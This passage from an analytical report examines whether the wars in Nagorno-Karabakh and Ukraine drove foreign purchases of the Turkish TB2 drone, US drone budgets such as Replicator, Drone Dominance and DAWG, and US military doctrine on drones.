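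The slowdown after January 2023 came soon after Russian air defences had driven the TB2 from the front in Ukraine. Buyers may have concluded that the drone was too vulnerable to air defences. Alternatively, most of the countries that wanted a cheap armed drone, could pay for one and were on good terms with Turkey may already have signed contracts. The totals alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

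### From contract to delivery

A signed contract shows that a government's view has changed, but its forces can't train with a drone until it arrives. The table gives the delay between contract and delivery for several buyers, calculated from dates that mostly come from Drone Wars UK. Where only the year of a future delivery is known, the delay is counted to January of that year and is therefore a minimum.

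| Buyer | Drone | Contract | First delivery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | TB2 | June 2020 | By autumn 2020 | About 3 months |
| Niger | TB2 | November 2021 | May 2022 | 6 months |
| Croatia | TB2 | November 2024 | November 2025 | 12 months |
| Romania | TB2 | April 2023 | Mid-2024 | About 14 months |
| Albania | TB2 | December 2022 | March 2024 | 15 months |
| Poland | TB2 | May 2021 | October 2022 | 17 months |
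| Kuwait | TB2 | June 2023 | July 2025 | 25 months |
| Malaysia | Anka-S (Turkish) | May 2023 | April 2026 | 35 months |
| Poland | SkyGuardian (US) | December 2024 | January 2027 (expected) | 25 months |
| Canada | SkyGuardian (US) | December 2023 | 2028 (expected) | At least 49 months |
| India | SeaGuardian and SkyGuardian (US) | October 2024 | 2029 (expected) | At least 51 months |

Most TB2 buyers waited 12 to 18 months for delivery. American drones usually took longer, though Poland expects to wait about as long for its SkyGuardians as Kuwait did for its TB2s. The countries that publish both order and delivery dates are not a random sample, and some of the dates are disputed. Baykar announced Kuwait's $370 million contract in January 2023, five months before the date in Drone Wars UK's list. Counting from Baykar's announcement would make Kuwait's wait 30 months.

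When drones arrive soon after an order, the buyer may not yet be able to operate them itself. Azerbaijan's new TB2s were in combat within about three months of the order, so Turkish contractors may have flown them. Niger had its six drones after half a year, but according to French media it was still training pilots and image analysts and building a base. Adoption-capacity theory predicts this pattern, in which the hardware arrives before the organisation that can use it.

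Poland was the first member of the European Union or NATO to buy the TB2. It ordered 24 in May 2021, six months after the truce in Karabakh (Drone Wars UK dates the deal to June). The first batch arrived in October 2022 and the last in May 2024. Although Poland had reacted within months to the evidence from Karabakh, the TB2 was already disappearing from the front in Ukraine by the time the first Polish crews had their aircraft. Poland leased American Reapers in early 2023 and ordered their successor at the end of 2024.

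Politics can delay armed drones longer than manufacturing does. The Dutch parliament voted to arm the country's Reapers in April 2022, less than two months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The cabinet approved the plan in May 2023, and the defence ministry confirmed armed flights only in August 2026, 52 months after the vote. Dating the Dutch response by the vote rather than by the first armed flights would therefore make it look more than four years faster.

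Late buyers of the TB2 often had modest plans for it. Albania's prime minister said the drones would help the police when they weren't needed for national defence, and the drones now patrol the country's borders. The Maldives use theirs to watch the sea. Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs partly for prestige. Buyers with these aims didn't need to believe that cheap drones can beat a well-defended army, so the TB2's failure in Ukraine gave them little reason to cancel.

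### Loitering munitions

CNAS claims that loitering munitions drew significant interest only after the 2020 war in Karabakh, but the evidence for this is thinner than the record of TB2 sales. The Filing Drawer's *droning on*, a newsletter that plotted the CNAS data, shows transfers from about 2018. A few early deals don't contradict a claim about significant interest, but they suggest that demand was already growing.

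The later growth is also hard to interpret. The United States and Poland sent large numbers of Switchblade and Warmate loitering munitions to Ukraine after the invasion, but this was military aid to a country under attack, so it is little evidence about whether Ukraine or anyone else had learned from Karabakh. Iran supplied its own models to Russia and Tajikistan, and to armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, probably more because of its alliances than because of Azerbaijan's videos.

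Transfer data also omit governments that responded by building their own weapons, because commissioning a domestic copy of the Harop, for example, involves no transfer. Polish industry makes the Warmate, so Poland appears in the CNAS data as a supplier of loitering munitions even if its army is a major customer. The omission probably matters more for loitering munitions, which are simpler to make than a TB2 because a TB2 has to fly for a day and return. Drone Wars UK's list doesn't supply the missing data, because it excludes all one-way drones.

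At most, these records show that trade in loitering munitions accelerated after 2020. How much the wars in Karabakh and Ukraine each contributed is unknown.

### Did the wars cause the sales?

Countries that ordered the TB2 after a famous victory might have bought it anyway. It was cheap, Turkey delivered it quickly and attached few political conditions, the United States refused to sell its own armed drones to many of the same customers, and several buyers had wars of their own to fight.

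The most direct argument that the wars mattered is about Africa. In *No Strings Attached*, Kurç (2023) attributes the rise in Turkish arms sales there to years of diplomacy, the absence of political conditions, and what he calls the "demonstration effect". Buyers with little money are wary of untested weapons, and they can see in a war what a weapon can do and under which conditions. Turkey had been courting African governments for two decades, and its diplomatic missions on the continent grew from 12 in 2009 to 48 in 2022, so Kurç reasons that diplomacy can't explain why orders rose from 2021. Togo, Niger, Ethiopia and Morocco all ordered Turkish drones after the war in Karabakh.

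US export restrictions can explain why buyers went to Turkey, but they can't explain why so many went at once, because the restrictions changed little in practice. They were in place long before 2020, and Washington still rarely exported armed drones after it loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime in July of that year.

Other conditions also changed around the same time. The Turkish lira lost 30 percent of its value in 2020, which made Turkish labour cheaper in dollars and left defence companies in need of foreign customers. Turkish defence exports fell 17 percent that year during the pandemic, so part of the 41 percent jump in 2021 was a recovery. Baykar was also expanding its factory, which could build more than 200 TB2s a year by September 2022, according to Crisis Group. If customers were already waiting, the added capacity would have raised sales by itself.

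*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical analysis of armed drones from 1994 to 2019, found that new supply can cause a surge in acquisitions without any famous battle. Until 2010, a country's form of government did not significantly affect whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. The study attributes the change to China's entry into the market, because China would sell to governments that could not buy elsewhere. It also found that threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation and that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

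Since the data end in 2019, the analysis can't test the effect of the 2020 wars. It does suggest that the purchases that followed could instead reflect a second supply shock, Turkey's rise as an exporter. Turkey sold to some of the same governments that bought from China and also to NATO democracies such as Poland, Romania and Croatia, so there were more possible buyers this time.

China's record is the best evidence that price and politics don't fully explain armed-drone sales. Crisis Group puts the TB2 at around $5 million and the Reaper at an estimated $20 million, but notes that Chinese and Iranian drones cost even less than the TB2. China also placed few restrictions on use and had been selling armed drones for years. If a low price, loose conditions and American refusals had been enough, Chinese sales should have risen sharply after 2020, as Turkish sales did. Instead, Turkey won most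 of the new armed-drone deals.

Quality or service may have set the Turkish drones apart. Crisis Group's analysts described Chinese drones as less precise and less able to fly long missions at high altitude, and Jordan and Iraq had been disappointed with theirs. Turkish companies share more technical know-how, according to industry representatives, and may send staff to a customer for a year or more. Speed also counted. Turkish Minute (2025), citing a report by the news agency AFP, quotes an unnamed Malian officer as saying that Turkey offered "a speed we don't have elsewhere", a comparison that included Russia and China.

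Technical superiority is a weaker explanation for the TB2's success. Péria-Peigné (2023), in *TB2 Bayraktar*, a paper from the French research institute Ifri, judges the drone's performance unexceptional. It carries less than 100 kilograms, cruises at 130 kilometres an hour and has no satellite link, so it must stay within 150 kilometres of its control station. He credits its success to a low price, a good range of small munitions, strong backing from the Turkish government, and the publicity it gained in Karabakh and Ukraine. Its manufacturer, Baykar, also faced little competition because most established manufacturers were concentrating on more expensive aircraft.

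His argument mostly supports a demonstration effect, though it is sometimes read as a case against one. If the TB2 is an average aircraft, its customers were responding to something other than its specifications. A Turkish industry representative told Crisis Group, about the videos from Ukraine, that "no fancy PR campaign could have had that impact". He had a product to defend, but sellers who deal with buyers every day are well placed to know what buyers mention.

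The United Arab Emirates did not need to rely on videos to judge the TB2, because it had backed Haftar in Libya and seen the drone fail in 2019 and win in 2020. By September 2022 Turkey had delivered 20 TB2s to the Emirates, according to Reuters, and the Emirates reportedly planned to buy 120. This suggests that informed observers still thought the aircraft worth having. The timing also fits a diplomatic explanation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*, summarising a Forbes analysis, explains that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had turned to China after the United States refused to sell to them, and moved to Turkish drones as relations with Ankara improved. Finland considered buying Turkish drones in 2022 while Turkey was blocking its entry to NATO. Serbia dropped its planned TB2 purchase after Turkey delivered the same aircraft to Kosovo.

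Wars at home are enough to explain some purchases. Ethiopia acquired 136 drones of 21 types from China, Turkey, Iran, Russia and Serbia, most of them around its war in Tigray. Buying from five countries at once suggests that the government took whatever it could get, and it probably would have bought drones without seeing footage from Karabakh. Rivalry also drives purchases. Algeria bought more Turkish and Chinese drones after Morocco received its first TB2s.

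World Peace Foundation's *Business as Usual* (2024) found that an established supply relationship was among the strongest predictors of future arms sales, along with the buyer's GDP and military spending. African purchases of Turkish drones fit this pattern. Six of the ten African countries that Kurç lists as buyers of Turkish armoured vehicles now have Turkish armed drones (Burkina Faso, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tunisia), a much higher share than in the rest of the continent. Existing ties help to predict which countries buy from Turkey, but are little help in predicting when.

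The wars probably did more to decide whose drones countries bought than whether they bought any. Armed drones reached 18 new countries in the nine years before 2020 without a comparable victory, and they would have kept spreading even if the wars had not happened. The jump in TB2 contracts between late 2020 and early 2023 is hard to explain without the publicity from the wars, but nobody has measured how much that publicity contributed.

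### A comparison that would settle it

A good test of whether fame increased orders would track each country's yearly orders for several drones that differ mainly in how famous they became. These would include the TB2 and drones that are roughly as cheap and sold with as few conditions, such as China's CH-4 and Wing Loong. The researcher would compare how orders for each model changed after November 2020 among countries that could have bought any of them, controlling for the buyer's GDP, military spending, existing suppliers, access to American drones and involvement in a war. The analysis should use order dates, because delivery dates also depend on how busy the factory is.

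If the demonstration caused the sales, orders for the TB2 should have risen faster than orders for other cheap armed drones within a year or two, whereas general demand should have raised orders for all of them together.

Comparing sales of the TB2 with those of Turkish Aerospace Industries' Anka and Aksungur drones, which are less famous but come from the same country under the same export policy, gives mixed evidence of a demonstration effect. In Drone Wars UK's list, only Tunisia had signed for an Anka or Aksungur before the war in Karabakh. Seven more countries have since ordered or reportedly received them: Algeria, Angola, Chad, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia. The TB2 went from at least four customers to 36. Its much larger gain in customers looks like a strong demonstration effect, but both customer bases grew eight- or ninefold, which looks like no effect.

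The starting numbers are too small to show which of these results is right. The TB2's fame may also have helped to sell other Turkish weapons, which would bias the comparison. Kurç quotes a sales director at another Turkish defence company who called the Bayraktar a "great advertisement". Comparing the TB2 with Chinese drones avoids that problem, but complaints in Jordan and Iraq had already damaged the Chinese drones' reputation.

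The TB2's losses in Ukraine offer a second test, this time of whether buyers respond to failure. If they learn from results, countries whose neighbours have modern air defences should have lost interest after mid-2022, while countries fighting insurgents without such defences had no reason to. If both groups kept ordering at the same rate, that would suggest that buyers remembered the early videos and ignored the later losses, or that they never expected the drone to survive a major war. Order records can't distinguish these explanations, but interviews with procurement officers could help.

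## United States drone spending from request to delivery

The Pentagon has to give Congress a written reason for almost every weapon it wants to buy, so American drone spending is easier to connect with particular wars than foreign orders for the TB2 are. The president sends Congress a request for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October, and Congress then appropriates a sum that may be very different. The Pentagon obligates the money by signing contracts, and manufacturers deliver months or years later.

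The services start drafting a request long before the money becomes available. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh came too late for the fiscal 2021 request, which had gone to Congress in February 2020. The first request it could have influenced was for fiscal 2022, dated May 2021. The fiscal 2023 request was probably almost finished when Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Loitering munitions before and after Karabakh

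The Switchblade is a loitering munition small enough for one soldier to carry and launch. The Army buys it as the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit P-40, Budget Line Item Justification* (2022) shows that the Army had bought 2,654 rounds before fiscal 2021 and none that year. The Army had $61.4 million for the system in fiscal 2022 and requested $37.9 million for fiscal 2023.

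Funding for the rounds rose from zero to $61.4 million in the first budget after Karabakh. The Army said it needed them to meet urgent requests from commanders in the field. It charged the 2023 money to operations in Iraq and Syria ($30.4 million) and in Afghanistan ($7.5 million), and attributed the drop from 2022 to 2023 to a "reduced replenishment requirement". The Army was apparently replacing its stocks for campaigns against insurgents rather than reacting to Karabakh by preparing to destroy tanks as Azerbaijan had done.

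The rest of the Army's missile budget was shrinking. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit P-1 FY 2022 President's Budget* (2021) lists $4.34 billion for Army missiles in 2020 and a request for $3.56 billion in 2022. Switchblades made up less than 2 percent of the 2022 request.

Even this small, established purchase was scheduled to take 31 months from the request to the last delivery. The Army planned to sign the contract for its 2022 rounds in August 2022 and to receive 100 a month from April to December 2023.

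The Marine Corps started its own programme before the war in Karabakh. In March 2019 the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which also covers the Marines, included a request for an initial $22 million for Organic Precision Fires, a family of munitions that Marines would launch from vehicles or by hand. ("Organic" means that a unit owns the weapon and does not need to call for aircraft or artillery.) The Marines justified the programme by citing a gap in their own fire support and did not mention any foreign war. Their schedule already included tests of swarming, and they expected to spend $20 million on procurement in 2022 and $27 million in each of the next two years. They had therefore planned this procurement 18 months before the war in Karabakh, although anyone who saw it begin in 2022 could easily have attributed it to that war.

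Journalists can make the same mistake about Ukraine. In August 2022, Marine Corps Times (2022) presented the Marines' 2023 request for loitering munitions as a response to lessons from Ukraine, although the Marines must have written most of it before the invasion. The request included money to experiment with a "fully autonomous, remotely operated" munition, a description that makes little sense under the Pentagon's definitions.

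By December 2025, almost seven years after the first request, the Marines had awarded production contracts for the hand-carried version to Teledyne FLIR and Anduril (Vander Velde, *On the Frontlines of Precision*, 2025).

By then, money was moving to other budget lines. The Navy asked for $125 million for 2026 to buy air and surface loitering munitions that regional commanders urgently wanted, according to *Expeditionary Loitering Munitions*, a page by the budget-tracking company HigherGov. The Army asked for nothing that year under its old Switchblade label. HigherGov's *Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS)* suggests that the Army may have completed its planned purchases. The lack of a request is poor evidence that the Army lost interest, because services often replace one programme with another under a different name.

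These budgets show no sign that Karabakh affected them, but the war did impress individual politicians. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 hearing held more than five years after the war, Senator Mike Rounds recalls meeting the author of a book on the war several years earlier. He says that Azerbaijan's drones took out more than 1,000 pieces of equipment in about 43 days. Hecht could confirm 563 from photographs. The senator's figure probably includes losses to other weapons.

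### Replicator

The first big American drone programme of the period was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. She promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of affordable drones within two years and learn to buy such weapons faster.

Hicks justified Replicator as a response to China, which she worried could outbuild the United States in almost anything. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind adoption-capacity theory, helped run the programme as a Pentagon official. In *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025), he lists the ships, submarines, drones and missiles China is building and adds, "They're doing all of them simultaneously."

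The war in Ukraine mattered to the argument as evidence about manufacturing. Ukrainian soldiers mostly bought and modified drones from DJI, a Chinese company with about 90 percent of the consumer market, and had little use for American ones. Hicks concluded that the United States had "a problem on the production side". The war thus helped start an American programme without anyone in the Pentagon having to decide whether drones could beat a well-defended army.

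In January 2025, in the last days of the administration that had created Replicator, senior Pentagon officials told Robertson that their own programme was on schedule. People who worked on it outside the Pentagon, including an executive at Anduril, which sells drones, mostly complained that it was too small. Press reports around the August 2025 deadline put deliveries in the hundreds.

Thousands of drones would still have been few by Ukrainian standards, since Ukraine was using more than 6,000 a day in 2025. The two are not fully comparable, though, because Replicator was meant for the Pacific and needed larger aircraft with a longer range.

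Later in 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Its director, General Steven Marks, has said all its systems are classified, so outsiders cannot count what it has received. Some larger one-way drones reached the troops. Senator Jack Reed said at the March 2026 hearing that US forces had used hundreds of them in the first days of the war with Iran.

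### The Drone Dominance programme

President Trump signed an executive order on drones in June 2025, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, followed it in July with a memorandum titled *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. Owen West, the Pentagon adviser who oversaw the resulting programme, told the senators that it aimed to build up American manufacturers, arm and train combat units, and overtake rivals technologically.

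The money came from a reconciliation law that Congress passed in the summer of 2025. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. The law set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, including just over $1 billion for FPV drones and others that weigh less than 20 pounds.

The programme buys drones through competitions called Gauntlets. For the first, in February 2026, the Pentagon invited 25 manufacturers to Fort Benning in Georgia. After two hours of training on each model, about 100 soldiers, Marines and special operations troops spent two weeks flying the drones on realistic missions, such as hitting a target 10 kilometres away in a forest. They scored the results and said whether they would take each drone to war. Travis Metz, the programme manager, then promised orders for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, with delivery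 to about 17 units over five months.

The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, was harder. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that troops made 1,858 flights with 23 models from 19 companies, and that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the best performers. Officials pointed to rapid progress from the first round, when only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres, to the second, when all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15. But the first figure counts drones and the second counts models, and a model passes if one of its drones reaches the distance. The share of second-round flights that reached 15 kilometres would be more useful.

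Officials' targets for the programme have varied:

| Date | Source | Number of drones |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Army announcement | About 340,000 over two years |
| March 2026 | Senator Roger Wicker, committee chairman | 300,000 by 2027 |
| September 2026 | Harper | More than 200,000 by 2027 |
| After the first Gauntlet | Orders | About 30,000 |
| After the second Gauntlet | Planned purchases | About 60,000 |

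The later figures are lower, though the figures may cover slightly different periods. Price may be one reason. The Army's announcement put the cost of 340,000 drones at $1 billion, or about $2,900 each. The first 30,000 cost $5,000 each, or $150 million in total, so the other 310,000 would have to average about $2,700. Metz hoped to get below $2,000 by the last round. Even $5,000 was far less than the $30,000 to $40,000 the military had been paying for a small drone, though Metz thought Ukrainian models cost between $500 and the low thousands.

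The orders and plans after two rounds total 90,000 drones, about as many as Ukraine used every two weeks in 2025. Metz expected Ukraine to build about 6 million in 2026.

Metz expected troops to fly most of the American drones in training exercises within months, and he thought the services would need hundreds of thousands a year for training alone. Even an order this large may therefore be a way to learn about FPV drones rather than a sign of firm belief in them.

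The harshest criticism at the hearing was about how the programme's leaders were learning from the war they cited. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that Ukrainians changed their drones every two weeks while the Pentagon held a competition every six months. Metz answered that companies would update the software far more often, sometimes nightly. American officers in eastern Europe had also told Shaheen that they had nobody in Ukraine studying the new technology. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked West and Metz whether they had been to Ukraine, West said he had last gone in 2018 and Metz said he had never been. Neither of the men in charge had seen the war at first hand, but the programme could also learn from members of Metz's team who had gone and from the Ukrainian companies that competed in the first Gauntlet.

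Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii raised the separate problem of distance in the Pacific. Metz conceded that the distances there are so great that FPV drones are unsuitable for many missions. Officials had drawn their evidence for the programme from Ukraine, but the Pentagon plans mainly for a war against China.

### The request for 2027

On 21 April 2026 the Pentagon published its largest-ever budget request, for $1.5 trillion. It sought $1.15 trillion through regular annual appropriations and $350 billion through another reconciliation bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

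Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the movement of supplies under attack. It also included $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. The total is $74.6 billion, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) rounds up. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* puts the total at "more than $70 billion" and reports that a year earlier officials had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons. The categories have changed somewhat, but the new request was more than four times as large.

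Most of the increase was for DAWG:

| Money for DAWG | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received for fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for 2027 in the regular budget | $1 billion |
| Requested for 2027 through reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| Total request for 2027 | $54.6 billion |

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* calculates a rise of 24,070 percent from $225.9 million. The request was larger than the Marine Corps' entire request of $52.8 billion, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The 24,070 percent figure may be too high, because Marks and Wicker both said in March that DAWG also had money from the 2025 reconciliation law, which the $225.9 million may not include.

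DAWG would not have spent all the money on drones, either. In October Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, broke down the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against them | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Staff and institutional systems | 4.3 |

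Less than a third would have gone directly to buying drones and other uncrewed systems.

Hurst said high-priority projects belonged in the reconciliation bill because the Pentagon would have more time to spend the money, many of the increases were meant to be one-time, and some of the technology was changing quickly. But Congress was less likely to pass this bill than the regular one. Breaking Defense noted on the day of the briefing that Democrats might win one chamber in the November elections.

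### What Congress offered instead

By June, two leading Republican appropriators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that the reconciliation bill would pass (Insinna, *'Not an option': Top Senate defense appropriator says third reconciliation bill unlikely*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee released a regular defence bill of $1 trillion the following day. That week Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, the department would have to make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems" to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026).

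In September Marks said he did not know whether DAWG would get its money. In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), he worries most about getting none. He also describes a special forces unit that was using six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills, and says he wants to settle on one or two.

In October, Hegseth again asked for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, as a one-time investment. This is almost certainly the same money as the $53.6 billion in the April request, which Breaking Defense also places in the reconciliation bill, though Oliverio treats the two as separate. Start-up funds for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had announced a few weeks earlier, depended on the same bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers,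 2026).

In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee put forward its own bill, worth almost $1.1 trillion. According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the bill moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the regular budget. It has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force that defends against drones. The committee spread the money across the services.

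If DAWG also keeps the $1 billion from its regular request, it will have about $4 billion. That is 7 percent of what the Pentagon asked for and almost 18 times what DAWG received for 2026.

None of this is law yet. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), the bill's text, is a Senate Appropriations Committee draft dated 15 November. The committee can still amend it, and the Senate and House would then have to agree on a final version. The reconciliation money looks very unlikely to be approved. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". In Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), he says that any smaller bill would have to address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. The war with Iran gave officials a new argument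 for drones but also used up money that might have paid for them.

### Which war justified which increase

The reasons that officials gave changed with each programme.

| Spending | War or rival that officials named | Their argument |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps munitions, from 2020 | None | A gap in the Marines' own firepower |
| Army Switchblades, 2022–2023 | Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan | Replacing stocks for current operations |
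| Replicator, 2023 | China | Chinese industry can outbuild American industry, as Ukraine's reliance on Chinese drones showed |
| Drone Dominance, 2025–2026 | Ukraine, later also Iran | Drones cause a "staggering" share of casualties, and American ones cost too much |
| DAWG, 2027 request | Ukraine and Iran | Cheap drones threaten expensive ships and bases |

The Iran war can't have prompted Drone Dominance, because Congress had approved the money months earlier. West still mentioned Iran to the senators, along with Colombia, Israel, Thailand and Cambodia. Officials tend to add the latest war to a case they are already making, so the wars they name are better evidence of what they think will persuade Congress than of what first changed their minds.

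The decisions behind the 2027 request are harder to date. The Pentagon published it about seven weeks after the war with Iran began, which left time to raise a figure but not to plan an entire programme. On the day of its release, General Steven Whitney, who helped prepare it, cited Ukraine's use of drones to fight other drones. In September, Marks mentioned Ukraine and Iran together and said that an enemy could use a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship.

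The lesson Marks took from Ukraine was mostly about organisation. His written statement, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), describes Rubicon, a Russian unit that has its own funding, buys its own equipment, trains its own operators, and hunts artillery and supply vehicles behind the Ukrainian front. He argues that having the technology matters less than organising to use it, which is close to what adoption-capacity theory would predict. The lesson also suited Marks, as the head of a new organisation.

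### How far budgets reveal beliefs

The Pentagon could ask for $53.6 billion through reconciliation without giving up anything else. The $1 billion for DAWG in the regular budget had to compete with ships, aircraft and pay, and it was less than a tenth of one percent of the $1.15 trillion total. By that measure, the Pentagon had much less faith in drones than one would infer from the larger request. But the services also have their own drone programmes outside DAWG, and $1 billion was more than four times DAWG's funding the year before.

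The structure of the request also conflicted with its purpose. A May commentary in Defense One (2026) welcomed DAWG as a permanent funding line after Replicator's improvised approach, though 98 percent of the request was for one-time money. One-time money can buy drones but cannot pay crews and maintain equipment year after year.

The Senate's draft suggests that appropriators favored missiles over DAWG when they had to choose. The Pentagon had requested $43.4 billion through reconciliation for multiyear contracts for missiles and interceptors such as the Tomahawk and the Patriot. The appropriators put $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts into the regular budget, or 93 percent of that request. They gave DAWG $3 billion of the $53.6 billion requested, less than 6 percent. Including the $2 billion for the counter-drone task force raises the share to 9 percent.

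Senators appear to have trusted missiles more than drones. They may also have doubted that an office that received $225.9 million one year could sensibly spend more than 200 times as much the next. Manufacturers of Patriots and Tomahawks already have designs, factories and prices, while DAWG would not discuss its systems in public.

The committee's own explanation concerns how the Pentagon asked for the money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that industry invests in response to steady yearly funding and that one-time money is spent more slowly. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the funds. The committee also criticised the military's "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields", so it evidently thought the military could learn from Ukraine.

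Michael's suggested trade-off would be better evidence of a change of mind, because the Pentagon would have to cut programmes that the services want to keep. It would request fewer crewed aircraft or expensive missiles in its regular budget and use the savings to buy cheap drones.

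## Doctrine, organisation and the pace of change

A defence ministry can ask for billions of dollars one year and drop the request the next. Doctrine changes more slowly, because officers from several branches have to agree on what every school and unit will teach. Doctrine manuals are therefore better evidence than budgets of what a whole military believes.

Changes in doctrine and organisation are better evidence that an army holds a belief than of where the belief came from. An army may adopt a method because of a war, or it may have chosen the method years earlier and cite the war as support. Dates help to distinguish the two cases. If a weapon or method was in an army's plans before a war, the idea did not come from that war, although the war may have led to more funding for the plan or silenced its critics.

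### A Marine Corps plan older than the wars

The US Marine Corps published its first report on Force Design 2030, a plan to reshape the service with China as the benchmark, in March 2020, six months before the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Under a 2021 concept, small units would operate within range of enemy missiles, give off few signals and help the fleet find and strike targets.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design 2030 Annual Update* came out in 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In it, the commandant traces the changes to experiments from 1997 to 1999 and a concept paper of July 2005. When the update came out, three infantry battalions were already testing loitering munitions. In mock battles, these and a new anti-armour weapon outperformed the 60-millimetre mortar in range, precision and lethality. The commandant concludes that small units with their own sensors and long-range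 weapons have an advantage, and adds that this is "also being demonstrated on global battlefields for all to see".

The Marines requested money for loitering munitions in March 2019, so the wars confirmed a decision they had already made.

The planners' own experiments did change the plan. They had wanted to cut the infantry battalion from 896 people to about 735, but after two years of mock battles they settled on 800 to 835. They kept seven cannon batteries instead of the planned five. They also concluded that their design for the new coastal regiment put too much emphasis on striking targets and too little on sensing, manoeuvre and deception.

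Australia had also planned early for loitering munitions. Its 2020 Force Structure Plan included them for the air force but provided no funding until 2025 or later, according to Rodney Barton's *The Use of Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (Defense.info, 2021). That timetable had not changed half a year after the Karabakh truce. Barton contrasts it with an American air-defence vehicle that went from urgent requirement to testing in 19 months.

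### The US Army's manuals

In 2022 the US Army replaced the 2017 edition of Field Manual 3-0, *Operations*, its main guide to how it fights. The new edition appeared two years after the war in Karabakh began and seven months after the invasion of Ukraine. General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, wrote in the foreword that lessons from both wars were shaping "multidomain operations", the Army's method for fighting on land together with forces in the air, at sea, in space and in cyberspace. The manual includes a case study of Karabakh.

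Recent wars probably gave the Army examples and urgency for an idea it was already pursuing. McConville also explained that multidomain operations had started as a concept and that the Army was now "solidifying it into doctrine". *Army Releases New Multidomain Operations Doctrine*, from the National Guard's association, NGAUS, reports that Rich Creed, who runs the Army's doctrine office, credited recent conflicts with inspiring several updates to the manual. The changes it describes include a scheme of five domains and three dimensions, which has little to do with drones.

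The next edition, from March 2025, is more likely to have changed because of a war. According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026), the edition has new case studies from Ukraine and tells commanders to "protect against constant observation" and to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible". In practice, a commander should let a machine meet the enemy before a soldier does. Creed's deputy, Robert Ault, linked both instructions to the threat from drones.

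The Army's manual on defending against drones is older than either war. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported its publication in April 2017, when the Army already considered drones a significant threat from both states and armed groups. The Army took more than six years to replace it. In the introduction to the new edition, *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)*, the U.S. Army (2023) told soldiers that enemy drones are "not a unique threat" and that countering them is not very different from countering a helicopter. The introduction and threats chapter name no war, although a table of examples includes the Shahed.

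Some of the Army's 2023 guidance fits the war in Ukraine badly. It lists "requires little training" among the advantages of multirotor drones. That is true of a camera drone, but Steckler reports that Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective. The guidance also describes how to locate an operator from the drone's radio control signal, but that does not work if the drone is controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

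The Army then revised its counter-drone doctrine more quickly. Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025), a notice on a military equipment site, announced a new edition in May 2025, 21 months after the previous one. By March 2026 the Army was revising that edition too.

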